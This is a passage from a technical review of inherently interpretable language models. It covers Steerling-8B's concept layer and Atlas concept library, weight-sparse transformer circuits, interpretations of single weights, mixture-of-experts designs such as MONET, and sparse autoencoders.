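Some information about a concept may remain in the unlabelled neurons, because a linear classifier can't detect every form in which they might store it. The experiments also used at most 14 concepts, from which a reader can learn that a sentence is about sport but very little else about why the model wrote it.

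### Atlas, a library of over 33,000 concepts

Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, to work with tens of thousands of concepts. Madsen and colleagues found no suitable existing list of concepts. An earlier dictionary had 40,000 entries, but they were common single words, which can't express ideas such as ranked-choice ballot counting. Lists made for specific tasks, such as judging sentiment, were too narrow. So they built their own library, Atlas, in three stages.

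The first stage collected possible concepts from real text. The team sampled 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and computer code, and cut them into 44 million chunks. Each chunk was a run of whole sentences, about 150 tokens long for general text and 256 for mathematics and code. An open language model, Mistral Small 3.1, gave each chunk about 10 to 15 short tags for its topic, purpose and style. For example, a chunk about rare Pokémon received tags such as "gaming", "shiny-mechanics" and "informational-guide". The tagging produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

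The second stage turned the tags into concepts. The software grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", into 80,000 clusters. The team used Mistral to rate how well the tags in each cluster fitted together, and dropped about 17,000 low-scoring clusters. They then used Mistral to write a short name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster. After the team merged near-duplicates, the library had over 33,000 concepts. About 38 per cent belong to science, which reflects the mix of documents the team sampled. The team drew up separate lists of labels, including about 80 for tone.

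In the third stage, the team trained a smaller model to recognise the concepts in new text and used it to label the whole training collection, about 11 billion chunks. The labels apply to chunks, not to individual words. A label is evidence that a concept is present, but the labels are positive-only, so a missing one doesn't show that the concept is absent.

The labels are noisy. On chunks the smaller model had not seen in training, an automated judge gave that model's labels an average relevance score of 2.94, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 3 means the concept is moderately present, and 2 means it has only a weak or tangential connection to the text. The judge was the same Mistral model that had written the tags and concept names. In small samples from the first two stages, people gave ratings about 0.4 points higher than the judge.

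### Do the concept names make sense to people?

A language model can write a fluent name for a group of texts that have nothing meaningful in common. To find out how often this had happened, Madsen and colleagues ran a study in two phases with human annotators. For each concept, they listed the words that were unusually common in chunks with that label. They ranked the words by

lift = P(word | concept) / P(word).

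If a word makes up 2 per cent of the words in chunks about a concept and 0.1 per cent of the words in all chunks, its lift is 20.

In the first phase, nine people saw the lists for 100 concepts without the Atlas names. They named each list they received and rated whether its words formed a recognisable concept. They judged the words recognisable as a concept in 55 per cent of responses, borderline in 27 per cent and incoherent in 17 per cent.

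In the second phase, eight people rated from 1 to 5 how well different names fitted a list, without knowing where each name came from. The names included the Atlas name, names that other participants had written, and the names of two related but different concepts.

| Source of the name | Mean fit |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Other participants | 3.50 |
| Concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Neighbouring concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

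The participants had named the concepts from the same word lists that the raters saw, while Mistral had worked from tags. The Atlas names did better despite this disadvantage, which is good evidence that they are not just fluent inventions. But the second phase covered only 34 concepts, about one in a thousand. The study also tested whether the names fit words in the training data, before any variable in Steerling-8B was involved, so a variable inside the model could still encode something different from its name, even if the name was well chosen.

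### Filling in text block by block

Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, which learns to restore masked tokens and generates text the same way. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because the mask gives the model a learned representation of missing information. They also argue that it suits concepts, which often span several words, because a diffusion model can work on a whole phrase instead of generating one token at a time, as an autoregressive model does.

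Ordinary masked diffusion is slow because every position can use information from every other position, so when one token changes, the software has to recompute the hidden states for the entire text. Steerling-8B avoids this with block-causal attention. It divides the text into blocks of 64 tokens, and each position can use information only from its own block and earlier ones. Token 70, for example, can use tokens 1 to 128 but not token 129. Once a block is finished, its stored results no longer change, so the software can reuse them while it fills in the next block.

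An earlier method with the same attention pattern processed both a masked and an unmasked copy of each training text, which roughly doubled the computation. Steerling-8B trains on a single copy and gives each block its own masking rate. In the company's benchmark tests, the model filled in one token at a time within a block, starting with the one it predicted most confidently.

### Splitting the hidden state into concepts

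The concept layer lies between the last ordinary layer and the calculation of the logits. It writes the final hidden state h as a sum of three parts:

h = Σ cᵢKᵢ + Σ dⱼUⱼ + r.

The first sum covers the known concepts from Atlas. A small network takes h as input and estimates how active each concept is, as a number cᵢ between 0 and 1. The model also learns an embedding Kᵢ, which is a list of numbers, for each concept during training. The second sum works the same way for about 100,000 unlabelled concepts, which have activations dⱼ and embeddings Uⱼ but no meanings fixed in advance. The last part, r, is the remainder.

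Researchers can try to name the unlabelled concepts afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports separate concepts for British spelling, "you" in six languages and broken text encoding. Each concept is built into the computation, but its name is an after-the-fact explanation and needs the same testing as any other.

The remainder r is h minus the two sums, so in normal use the three parts always add up to h, even if the concepts are meaningless. In the worst case, r alone could determine the prediction. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact decomposition can still be uninformative, and they rely on training to prevent this.

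*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version without a remainder, in which all information had to pass through known or unlabelled concepts. Guide Labs kept a remainder in the final model because leaving it out reduced performance too much.

### The four losses

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

total = language loss + λ₁ · concept loss + λ₂ · reconstruction loss + λ₃ · independence loss.

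The language loss is the usual one for restoring masked tokens, but it applies to the output of the concept layer.

The concept loss trains the known concepts to match the Atlas labels. Because a label applies to a whole chunk, the model first combines its estimates for the masked tokens in that chunk. If it gives "sports" activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three tokens, the combined probability that the concept occurs at least once is

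1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.784.

One confident token is therefore enough to satisfy the label, and the model can learn for itself which words express the concept. The formula also lowers the probability of every concept without a label, so it sometimes penalises the model for detecting a concept the labelling software missed.

The reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled concepts to represent what the known ones leave out. The software subtracts the embeddings of the correct known concepts from h and penalises the squared difference between the result and the unlabelled part. If the unlabelled part and the known concepts both match their targets, the remainder is zero.

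The independence loss discourages the unlabelled part from repeating what the known concepts encode. It grows when the numbers in the two parts rise and fall together across many tokens. It has the same purpose as the adversarial classifier in CB-LLM but doesn't need a second network. Like that classifier, it detects only linear relationships.

The training software also removes the remainder at random, so the model can't depend on it completely. It did this 10 per cent of the time in the main training run and 30 per cent of the time in a later stage.

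### Using the correct concepts early in training

At the start of training, the model's concept estimates are poor, and predicting words from them would teach it little. The software therefore replaces the estimated known concepts with the correct ones from Atlas, and the unlabelled part with its target, the hidden state h minus the correct known concepts. These two replacements add up to h, so the model can learn to predict words from its full hidden state while its concept estimates improve.

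Replacing the model's estimates with the correct labels is also meant to prevent leakage. When the model predicts words from its own estimates, the language loss can push extra information into them, so that a "sports" activation of 0.61 instead of 0.64 might come to signal something unrelated to sport. The correct labels cannot carry such signals because they are only 0 or 1 and come from outside the model. Koh and colleagues' original work included a version that always trained the second step on correct concepts. But Steerling-8B has to use its own estimates after training, because new text has no labels. Madsen and colleagues therefore replaced the known concepts every time at first, then lowered the rate to half during the main run of 1.2 trillion tokens and to zero during a further 150 billion tokens.

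In this later stage, they also limited each prediction to the 32 most active known concepts and the 128 most active unlabelled ones. A list of 160 contributions is still long, but a person can sort it and read the largest ones.

The later stage also trained the model for steering. The software added a concept's embedding to the hidden states at words that expressed the concept. Two extra losses then trained the model to activate that concept and to give more probability to related words. Madsen and colleagues added this step because the main run hadn't included such changes and the model didn't respond to them reliably.

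### Tracing an output to concepts

The logit for a token y is the product of the hidden state with that token's stored weights W_y. Because the hidden state is a sum, the logit is also a sum:

ℓ_y = Σ cᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ dⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + r · W_y.

The contribution of a known concept is its activation multiplied by the effect of its embedding on that token. Suppose the model is deciding whether to write "goal" next. With made-up numbers, the calculation might look like this:

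| Part of the hidden state | Calculation | Contribution to the logit for "goal" |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.8 × 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Informal tone | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.3 |
| All unlabelled concepts | sum of many terms | 1.1 |
| Remainder | r · W_y | 0.6 |
| Total | | 4.0 |

The named concepts contribute 2.3 of the logit's 4.0, or 57.5 per cent. The unlabelled concepts contribute 27.5 per cent and the remainder 15 per cent. Setting the sports activation to zero while holding everything else fixed lowers the logit to exactly 2.0, as the explanation predicts.

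A concept's effect on the model's choice also depends on how much it contributes to the other tokens. Suppose the only alternative to "goal" is "plan", with a logit of 3.0 and no contribution from sports. Removing the sports concept lowers the probability of "goal" from about 73 to 27 per cent. But if the alternative were "match", sports might add 1.9 to its logit too. The concept would then barely affect the choice between the two words, even though it makes the largest contribution to each. Explaining why a model chose one word over another requires comparing the contributions to both.

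People can use the same sum to edit the output, but simply subtracting a concept's contribution can have side effects. A concept lowers the logits of some tokens, so removing it raises those logits. In one example, subtracting a concept for academic and commercial publishing promoted the unrelated words "problem" and "breakpoints". To suppress a concept in Steerling-8B, the software therefore subtracts only the concept's positive contributions.

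For a longer passage, the software adds up each concept's contributions over all the tokens in a chunk. These totals show which concepts the output came from, but not why the model activated them.

### Tracing an output to the prompt and the training data

To find out which words in the prompt mattered, Madsen and colleagues use a method called Integrated Gradients. The software replaces a token's embedding with the embedding of the mask and then moves it back to the real one in S small steps. At each step, it calculates the gradient ∇ℓ_y, which measures how strongly the logit responds to small changes in the embedding. The token's score is

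(1/S) Σ (T_token − T_mask) · ∇ℓ_y,

where T_token and T_mask are the two embeddings. If the logit is 3.1 with a word masked and 4.0 with it present, the word's score should be close to 0.9. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo also apply the method to a concept's activation instead of a logit, which shows which words in the prompt activated that concept. Together, the two kinds of attribution link the prompt to the concepts and the concepts to the output.

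The mask is a better starting point than the blank or random inputs that researchers often use with other models, because Steerling-8B learned to process masks during training. But each position in the training texts held either a real token or a mask, never a mixture of the two. The method's intermediate steps are such mixtures, so it only partly meets the condition that changed states should be of a kind that training covered.

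Software traces Steerling-8B's output to its training data by search. It stores a list of 1,024 numbers for each of the 11 billion training chunks. For a chunk of output, it averages the model's hidden states, uses a small network to convert the average into another such list, and looks up the training chunks with the most similar lists. A person can then open the source documents.

Training text that resembles an output may not be what caused the model to write it. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), its February release announcement, Guide Labs said that the model could trace an output to the training data that "drove" it. In their later paper, Madsen and colleagues claim only similarity and explicitly deny that the search measures cause. The similarity is also indirect, because the stored numbers come from the labelling model, not from Steerling-8B. This is the weakest of the three kinds of attribution,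 but it can still help someone find a likely source or check a fact.

### Predicting from training examples

*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes the link to training data part of the prediction. Its model, PRISM, uses learned vectors called prototypes in place of named concepts. PRISM compares each final hidden state with all the prototypes, keeps the most similar ones (for example, 16 out of 1,024), and computes the logits from a weighted sum of these and a remainder. One extra loss pulls each prototype towards hidden states that occur in real text, and another pulls those hidden states towards their nearest prototype. A person can therefore see what a prototype represents by looking up the training passages around it. In a children's story about fixing a broken object, one prototype raised the logit for "bit" after "with a little", and its neighbouring passages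 contained similar stock phrases. Another prototype supported "love" and "care".

In a model trained on such stories, removing the prototypes increased the loss by about 8 nats, while removing the remainder increased it by about 0.6, so the predictions depended mainly on the prototypes. Ley and colleagues also tried adding prototypes to an already trained model. They measured how closely the prototypes match hidden states from real text, where 1 is a perfect match. The best of these versions scored 0.47, while a model trained with prototypes from the start scored 0.99 with almost the same loss.

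## The case for language models with few connections or many small experts

Steerling-8B's concepts explain only the last step of its computation, which comes after dozens of ordinary layers. Some researchers want the whole internal computation to be simple enough to follow, even if nobody has named its parts in advance.

Even if researchers knew every feature in a language model, they could still misread the connections between them. Features in superposition overlap, so a neuron that reads one feature from the hidden state also picks up a little of many others. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, calls the resulting connections interference weights. They are irrelevant or even harmful to the model's behaviour, but they look like any other connection. Two components that never interact on real text can therefore appear strongly linked. Some researchers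 have tried to avoid these false links by training models with very few connections, and others by dividing each layer into many small networks and using only a few of them for each token.

### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary, or dense, network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes using many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes how an OpenAI team led by Leo Gao tested this idea on small models that write Python code. Most of the models had eight layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers.

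A weight of zero is equivalent to a missing connection. After every training step, the software keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It still calculates an update for every weight, so a missing connection can return if its update is large enough. Training starts with all connections available, and the fraction kept falls steadily, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

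In a dense model, a neuron that reads from a hidden state of 2,048 numbers has 2,048 incoming weights. If only one weight in 100 remains, it has about 20. A neuron that uses a concept needs a connection to every entry of the hidden state that the concept is spread over, so a widely spread concept uses up many of its few connections. Training therefore favours giving each concept its own entry. Researchers can also widen the hidden state without adding nonzero weights, which leaves more room for separate concepts.

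The team also kept only the largest quarter of the values active at many points inside the model. They added a separate table of how strongly each token predicts the next one, whose values are added directly to the logits so that the sparse weights don't have to store this simple information.

### Finding the circuit for a task

Leo Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two tokens. In one, it has to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it has to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two.

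For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit consists of nodes connected by edges, and each edge is a nonzero weight. A node is a single neuron, a single entry in one of the lists that attention computes, or a point where a layer reads or writes one entry of the hidden state. The researchers call these entries channels. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel therefore forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

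To find the circuit, the researchers gave every node a switch and trained the switches while leaving the model's weights alone. A node that is switched off keeps the same value on every input, namely its average over the training text. The training minimises

task loss + c · (number of nodes switched on),

where c controls how strongly the method favours small circuits. A switch is either on or off, so a tiny adjustment usually changes nothing and gives the training software no information about which way to move. The software gets round this by using a smooth curve in place of the switch when it calculates adjustments. Afterwards it searches for the number of nodes that just reaches a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86 per cent. The same switches apply to every prompt and every position, so the circuit describes how the model does the task in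 general.

This procedure freezes everything outside the circuit, so it tests whether the circuit is sufficient. To test whether the circuit is necessary, the researchers froze it and left the rest of the model running. The model performed much worse on the tasks, so the rest of the model could not replace the circuit.

Freezing nodes at their average is a fairly lenient test. Causal scrubbing is stricter. It gives each supposedly irrelevant node the value it had on another input, and swaps values that supposedly mean the same thing. Leo Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass this test, and *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) presents evidence that the circuits misrepresent the model's computation.

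### A circuit that closes a quotation mark

Python accepts text in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. After `print("hello`, the model should predict `")`, and after `print('hello` it should predict `')`. The circuit for this task has to find the opening mark, identify its type and carry that information to the end of the text.

It does so with the help of an attention head, a unit that copies information from earlier positions. At the current position the head computes a number or list of numbers called a query, and at every available position it computes a key and a value. The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that position's value. The published circuit works in four steps:

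1. The embedding of the opening token, `("` or `('`, enters the first MLP layer. One neuron there detects a quotation mark of either kind and writes a positive number to channel 985. Another writes to channel 460, with a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses channel 985 as its key and channel 460 as its value. The key therefore shows where the quotation mark is, and the value shows its type.
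3. At the end of the text, the head's query is a positive constant. The opening mark has the best-matching key, so the head gives it most of the weight and copies its value.
4. A positive value raises the logit for `")`, and a negative value raises the logit for `')`.

To illustrate the third step, suppose the query is 6, and the key is 1 at the quotation mark and 0 at ten other tokens. The head converts the products of query and key into weights the way a model converts logits into probabilities, so the quotation mark receives e⁶/(e⁶ + 10), or about 97.6 per cent, of the weight. If the mark's value is +1 when it is double and −1 when it is single, and the other tokens have a value of 0, the head outputs about +0.98 or −0.98.

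The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four central components are the two neurons, the channel that compares queries with keys and the channel that carries the value. Together they have 41 edges, including the 9 in the circuit. Leo Gao and colleagues think someone might be able to find such a circuit by reading the weights, without choosing a task first, because there are so few edges.

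One channel in the circuit has a clear meaning across all kinds of training text. It is positive inside double quotation marks, negative inside single ones and close to zero elsewhere. The researchers picked it as a good example, and not every node is as easy to interpret. They studied only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work.

The circuit for closing lists tests the explanation better, because the researchers used it to predict mistakes. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and a later head chooses the double closing bracket if the average is high enough. If two open brackets occur among 20 tokens, the average is 0.1, but among 200 tokens it is 0.01. As this predicts, the model treated long nested lists as simple ones. Adding unmatched open brackets in a comment before a simple list caused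 the opposite mistake.

These predictions were about inputs that the researchers had not used to find the circuit. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim, and the strongest requires this kind of evidence. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so studying the sparse circuit exposed a weakness that ordinary models share.

### Circuit sizes and bridges to dense models

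Leo Gao and colleagues tested whether sparse training made circuits smaller by comparing a sparse model with a dense one that had about the same loss on text like the training data. They pruned both models to the same task loss and averaged the number of remaining edges across tasks. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, and the advantage held over a range of target losses.

A small circuit can still be hard to understand. In harder tasks, some concepts remain spread over several nodes that also have other functions. Some nodes carry information in how active they are, so an explanation has to cover how strongly they activate as well as when. In the bracket circuit, for example, a stronger signal means deeper nesting.

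Widening the models while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed lowered their loss and shrank their circuits. But sparse models need far more computation than dense models of equal ability, and the team struggled to keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still lists this as an open problem. In a forum post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls having to train a new model "a downside of our approach", which the team accepts because the approach produces such clean circuits.

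The team therefore also tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with a set of bridges, which translate hidden states between the two models before each attention and MLP part. Each bridge has an encoder from dense to sparse and a decoder back. Besides the usual language loss, training penalises three things:

- The translated hidden states differ from the real ones.
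- The dense model runs up to some layer, the sparse model finishes the computation, and the output differs from the dense model's own.
- The sparse model starts, the dense model finishes, and the output again differs from the dense model's own.

A researcher can then change one readable channel in the sparse model, multiply the change by the decoder's weights for that channel and add the result to the dense model's hidden state. In one experiment, the dense model received text with an opening double quotation mark. The researchers set the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type to "single" and added the corresponding change to the dense model's hidden state, which steeply increased the dense model's probability of closing the quotation with a single mark.

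A second experiment, on a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, also changed the dense model's output in the expected direction, but less strongly. Both experiments used small four-layer models, and Leo Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. Bridges give a kind of after-the-fact explanation, because the readable model is separate from the one people use.

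### Explaining single weights

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether one short description could cover all the cases in which a weight matters across the model's training text.

For each weight, the researchers ran the model with and without it and compared the predictions at every position. They gave Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, the positions that accounted for 90 per cent of the total change, with eight tokens of context on either side of each. Gemini wrote a short Python function that returns "true" wherever the weight should matter. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the function checked only for the words "import" and "from". The software requested 100 functions per weight and kept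 the best.

To score a function, the researchers removed the weight everywhere and then restored it in selected places. Let T be the rise in loss when the weight is missing everywhere, A the rise when it is present only where the function returns "true", and B the rise when it is present only in the other places. The two measures are

recovery = 1 − A/T and inverse = 1 − B/T.

A good description has a recovery close to 1 and an inverse close to 0. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0004 nats. Restoring it only at positions where the function returns "true" reduces the rise to 0.00004, for a recovery of 0.9. Restoring it only at the other positions leaves a rise of 0.00036, for an inverse of 0.1. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, which is 0.9 here, above the pass mark of 0.75. The researchers rejected functions that returned "true" at more than half of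 all positions, because a description that fits almost every position would recover the loss without explaining the weight.

With 100 attempts, a function may fit one sample of text by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore divided their text into 12 slices, used one to write and choose the functions, and tested them on the others. In the strictest test, a function's average score over ten new slices had to reach the pass mark and be clearly higher than noise could explain. They applied the method to samples of nonzero MLP weights from four models: OpenAI's sparse model, a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on varied text.

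| Model | Pass rate on the original text | Pass rate on new text | Strictest test, ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models allow the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and training text. Dense models may do worse partly because each weight matters less, which makes its effect harder to measure. But the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the strictest test.

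Even in OpenAI's model, 85 per cent of the nonzero weights failed that test. Some of them may have a clear role that the functions could not express, since most functions looked at only one token. For example, one weight helps prevent the model from closing a quotation too early. Its best description scored −0.98 when the function could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use up to eight earlier ones. The pass rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

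A description of when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight contributes to the computation, but it can add detail to an explanation of a neuron. For example, one neuron in OpenAI's model responded mainly to numbers, and its nine incoming weights included separate ones for numbers with one, two and three digits.

### Limiting how many parts are active

A model can also keep its connections but use only a few neurons at a time. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each MLP layer had 8,192 neurons but kept only the eight largest activations for each token and set the rest to zero. To test whether the neurons were interpretable, the researchers had a language model describe 100 of them and use the descriptions to predict which new examples would activate each one. The predictions were right 86.6 per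 cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50 per cent for guessing.

The model's circuits were small too. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95 per cent of the probability it had in the full model. For 14 of 15 more prompts, the researchers found a circuit of no more than 50 neurons that reached this level. The median was 12 neurons. Each of these circuits explains one prediction, whereas the OpenAI circuits must work for every example of a task.

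In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) replaced the activations in each layer with a sum of a few vectors from a learned list, so each vector is either on or off. They found vectors for months and negative emotions in language models with up to 410 million weights, and they could change the topic of the generated text by switching on chosen vectors.

In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) removed the constant terms from a model's layers so that the contributions of the input words add up exactly to the output score. In tests on text classifiers, hiding the words with the largest contributions reduced the model's confidence more than hiding the words chosen by after-the-fact explanation methods.

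### Many small experts

A mixture-of-experts model divides the MLP part of a layer into separate networks called experts. A router scores each expert for the current token, and only the highest-scoring experts process it. Developers use this design mainly for efficiency, because the model can have very many weights but use only some of them for each token. Yutong Gao and colleagues note in their survey that ordinary mixture-of-experts models are trained to spread work evenly among the experts, not to give each one a clear meaning. These models also have relatively few experts, so a single expert usually handles many unrelated subjects.

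Some researchers want to use so many experts that each can specialise in one concept. The forum post *A research bet on SAE-like expert architectures* compares these experts to the features that sparse autoencoders try to recover from trained models. If experts specialise during training, they are already part of the model's computation, so researchers don't have to reconstruct them afterwards.

Large numbers of experts are difficult to store. In an earlier design called PEER, every expert is a network with a single neuron. With hidden states of 2,048 numbers, one million such experts would need about 4.3 billion weights in every layer.

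Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, solved this by building experts from interchangeable halves. Each layer of their model stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves. Any first half can combine with any second half, which makes 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. Without constant terms, the expert made from first half i and second half j computes

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx).

Here x is the hidden state, the weights Uᵢ turn it into a shorter list of numbers, σ is the neurons' nonlinear function, and the weights Vⱼ turn the result into an output. Storing 1,024 halves takes 1/512 as many weights as storing 262,144 complete experts of the same size.

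The router scores the two kinds of half separately. If it gives first half 32 a score of 0.5 and second half 49 a score of 0.4, the expert made from them has a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. With aᵢ and bⱼ for the two sets of scores, the output of the layer is

Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼVⱼσ(Uᵢx) = (Σⱼ bⱼVⱼ)(Σᵢ aᵢσ(Uᵢx)).

The right-hand side shows why the model can run efficiently. The software combines the results of the first halves and then applies the second halves, so it never computes the 262,144 experts one by one. The full model has several sets of routing scores, and a similar rearrangement works for all of them. But the experts are not independent, because each shares its first half with 511 others and its second half with another 511.

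Park and colleagues also tried splitting each expert into left and right halves, which improved benchmark results. In both versions, one extra loss trains the model to use all the halves, and another trains the router to choose confidently for each token. The models had between 850 million and 4.1 billion weights.

### What the experts specialise in

Park and colleagues found experts that respond to chemical formulas, the names of US states, and physicists associated with electromagnetism. Two experts responded to the letters "Bay", one in "Bay Area" and the other in "Bayesian", so they depended on context as well as spelling. These are selected examples, and the descriptions can be imprecise. For an expert that responded to the word "cartilage", one description generated by a version of the model was of a thin membrane that protects living tissue.

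Deleting experts provides stronger evidence, because it shows whether the model depends on them for a subject. The researchers assigned an expert to a subject if the router chose it at least twice as often for that subject as for any other. They then deleted each subject's experts in turn and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Deleting the chemistry experts lowered the chemistry score by 5.5 percentage points, and deleting the biology experts lowered the biology score by 4.7. Scores in other subjects usually changed much less. However, deleting the law experts lowered the law score by only 0.8 points. Scores also had little room to fall, since MONET models of this size scored only about 35 per cent overall and guessing gives 25 per cent.

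The effect was clearer in a version trained on computer code. Removing the experts for Python lowered the model's success rate by 30.6 percentage points on Python problems and by an average of 1.1 points on problems in five other languages. Removing the experts for JavaScript lowered it by 9.1 points on JavaScript problems and by an average of 1.4 points on problems in the other languages.

The researchers also deleted the experts whose activity was most closely linked to toxic text. Removing 4.1 per cent of all experts lowered the probability of toxic output after a toxic prompt from 92.6 to 76.8 per cent and did not change the average benchmark score. Removing 14.4 per cent lowered the probability to 56.4 per cent and the benchmark score by about one point. Much of the toxic behaviour therefore depended on experts that the method had not identified.

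For comparison, Park and colleagues examined OLMoE, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model. None of its experts met the same criterion for specialising in a subject, so they deleted the expert that each subject activated most. Scores often fell in other subjects too.

The neurons inside ordinary experts may still be easier to interpret than those in dense networks. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports tests of how well a probe could detect a concept from the activity of a few neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, the best single neuron often did almost as well as a larger group, while in dense models one neuron was usually much less informative. The paper covers 12 models and finds that neurons respond more cleanly to single concepts when the model uses fewer experts at a time. This is compatible with the results for OLMoE, because an expert can handle many subjects while each of its neurons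 responds to only one concept. However, the model may not use the information a probe detects.

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoE-X, a model that aims to make the inside of each expert interpretable by design. MoE-X limits the number of experts that process each token, and uses ReLU neurons so that many of the values inside those experts are exactly zero. MONET instead relies on a very large number of experts, which, according to Yutong Gao and colleagues, makes training more likely to leave some of them underused.

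## The case for explaining a high-performing model after training

Developers normally have to train a weight-sparse model, or one with thousands of small experts, from scratch. Researchers can instead build separate tools to explain a model that a company has already trained for performance. These tools don't change the model's weights, so they don't affect its performance. They also apply to systems that people already use, including several of Anthropic's commercial Claude models.

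These methods can also find things nobody was looking for. A concept bottleneck starts from a list of concepts that someone has to draw up. Even the 33,000 concepts in Atlas describe what a passage is about or how it is written, not steps in a computation, such as choosing a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues argue in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that simple tools such as probes can often test a hypothesis about a model, but that thinking of the right hypothesis is usually harder. They expect this to become more difficult as models grow more capable, so they want methods that assume as little as possible about what a model contains.

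An incomplete explanation of a model can still be useful if researchers measure what it leaves out and check its main claims by intervening in the model. Rudin objected that a simple explanation of a complicated model must be wrong for some inputs. Supporters of explaining models after training can accept this, because they aren't trying to replace the model with its explanation.

### Sparse autoencoders

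A sparse autoencoder estimates the directions of features in superposition and which of them are active in each hidden state. Researchers run the language model on a large collection of unlabeled text, record its hidden states after one layer, and train the autoencoder to rebuild each state from a few features. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), this takes orders of magnitude less computation than training the language model.

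In a common version, the encoder turns the hidden state h into a much longer list z, with one activation for each feature:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e).

Each row of W_e measures how strongly h points in one direction. The numbers in b_e are usually negative, so together with the ReLU they act as thresholds. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state as a weighted sum of feature directions, which are the columns of W_d:

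ĥ = W_d z + b_d.

Training reduces the sum of a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term is the squared distance between the real hidden state and the rebuilt one. The second grows with the total activation of the features, and λ sets the weight of this term.

The three arrows from the superposition example, A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), show why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the hidden state is (2, 0) and λ is 0.4. There are many ways to build this state from the arrows:

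| Activations of A, B, C | Rebuilt state | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.8, 0, 0 | (1.8, 0) | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The first two rows both rebuild the state perfectly, so they have the same reconstruction error, but the penalty is lower for the second because it uses a single feature. An encoder with the arrows as its rows and thresholds of −0.2 produces the third row. The products of h with the three arrows are 2, −1 and −1. Adding the thresholds gives 1.8, −1.2 and −1.2, and the ReLU then gives 1.8, 0 and 0.

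The third row has the lowest possible loss, although its reconstruction isn't exact. The penalty favors slightly understating every activation, which leaves a remainder of (0.2, 0) that belongs to no feature. Designers also have to limit the length of the decoder's directions. Otherwise, training could avoid the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions very long.

The example assumed that the arrows were known, but a real autoencoder has to learn its directions from many hidden states, and it doesn't name them. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to find out what a feature represents. Researchers can read the passages on which it is most active, or add its decoder direction to the model's hidden state and see how the output changes. *Position* (2025), which recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, calls a feature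 interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept.

### Transcoders

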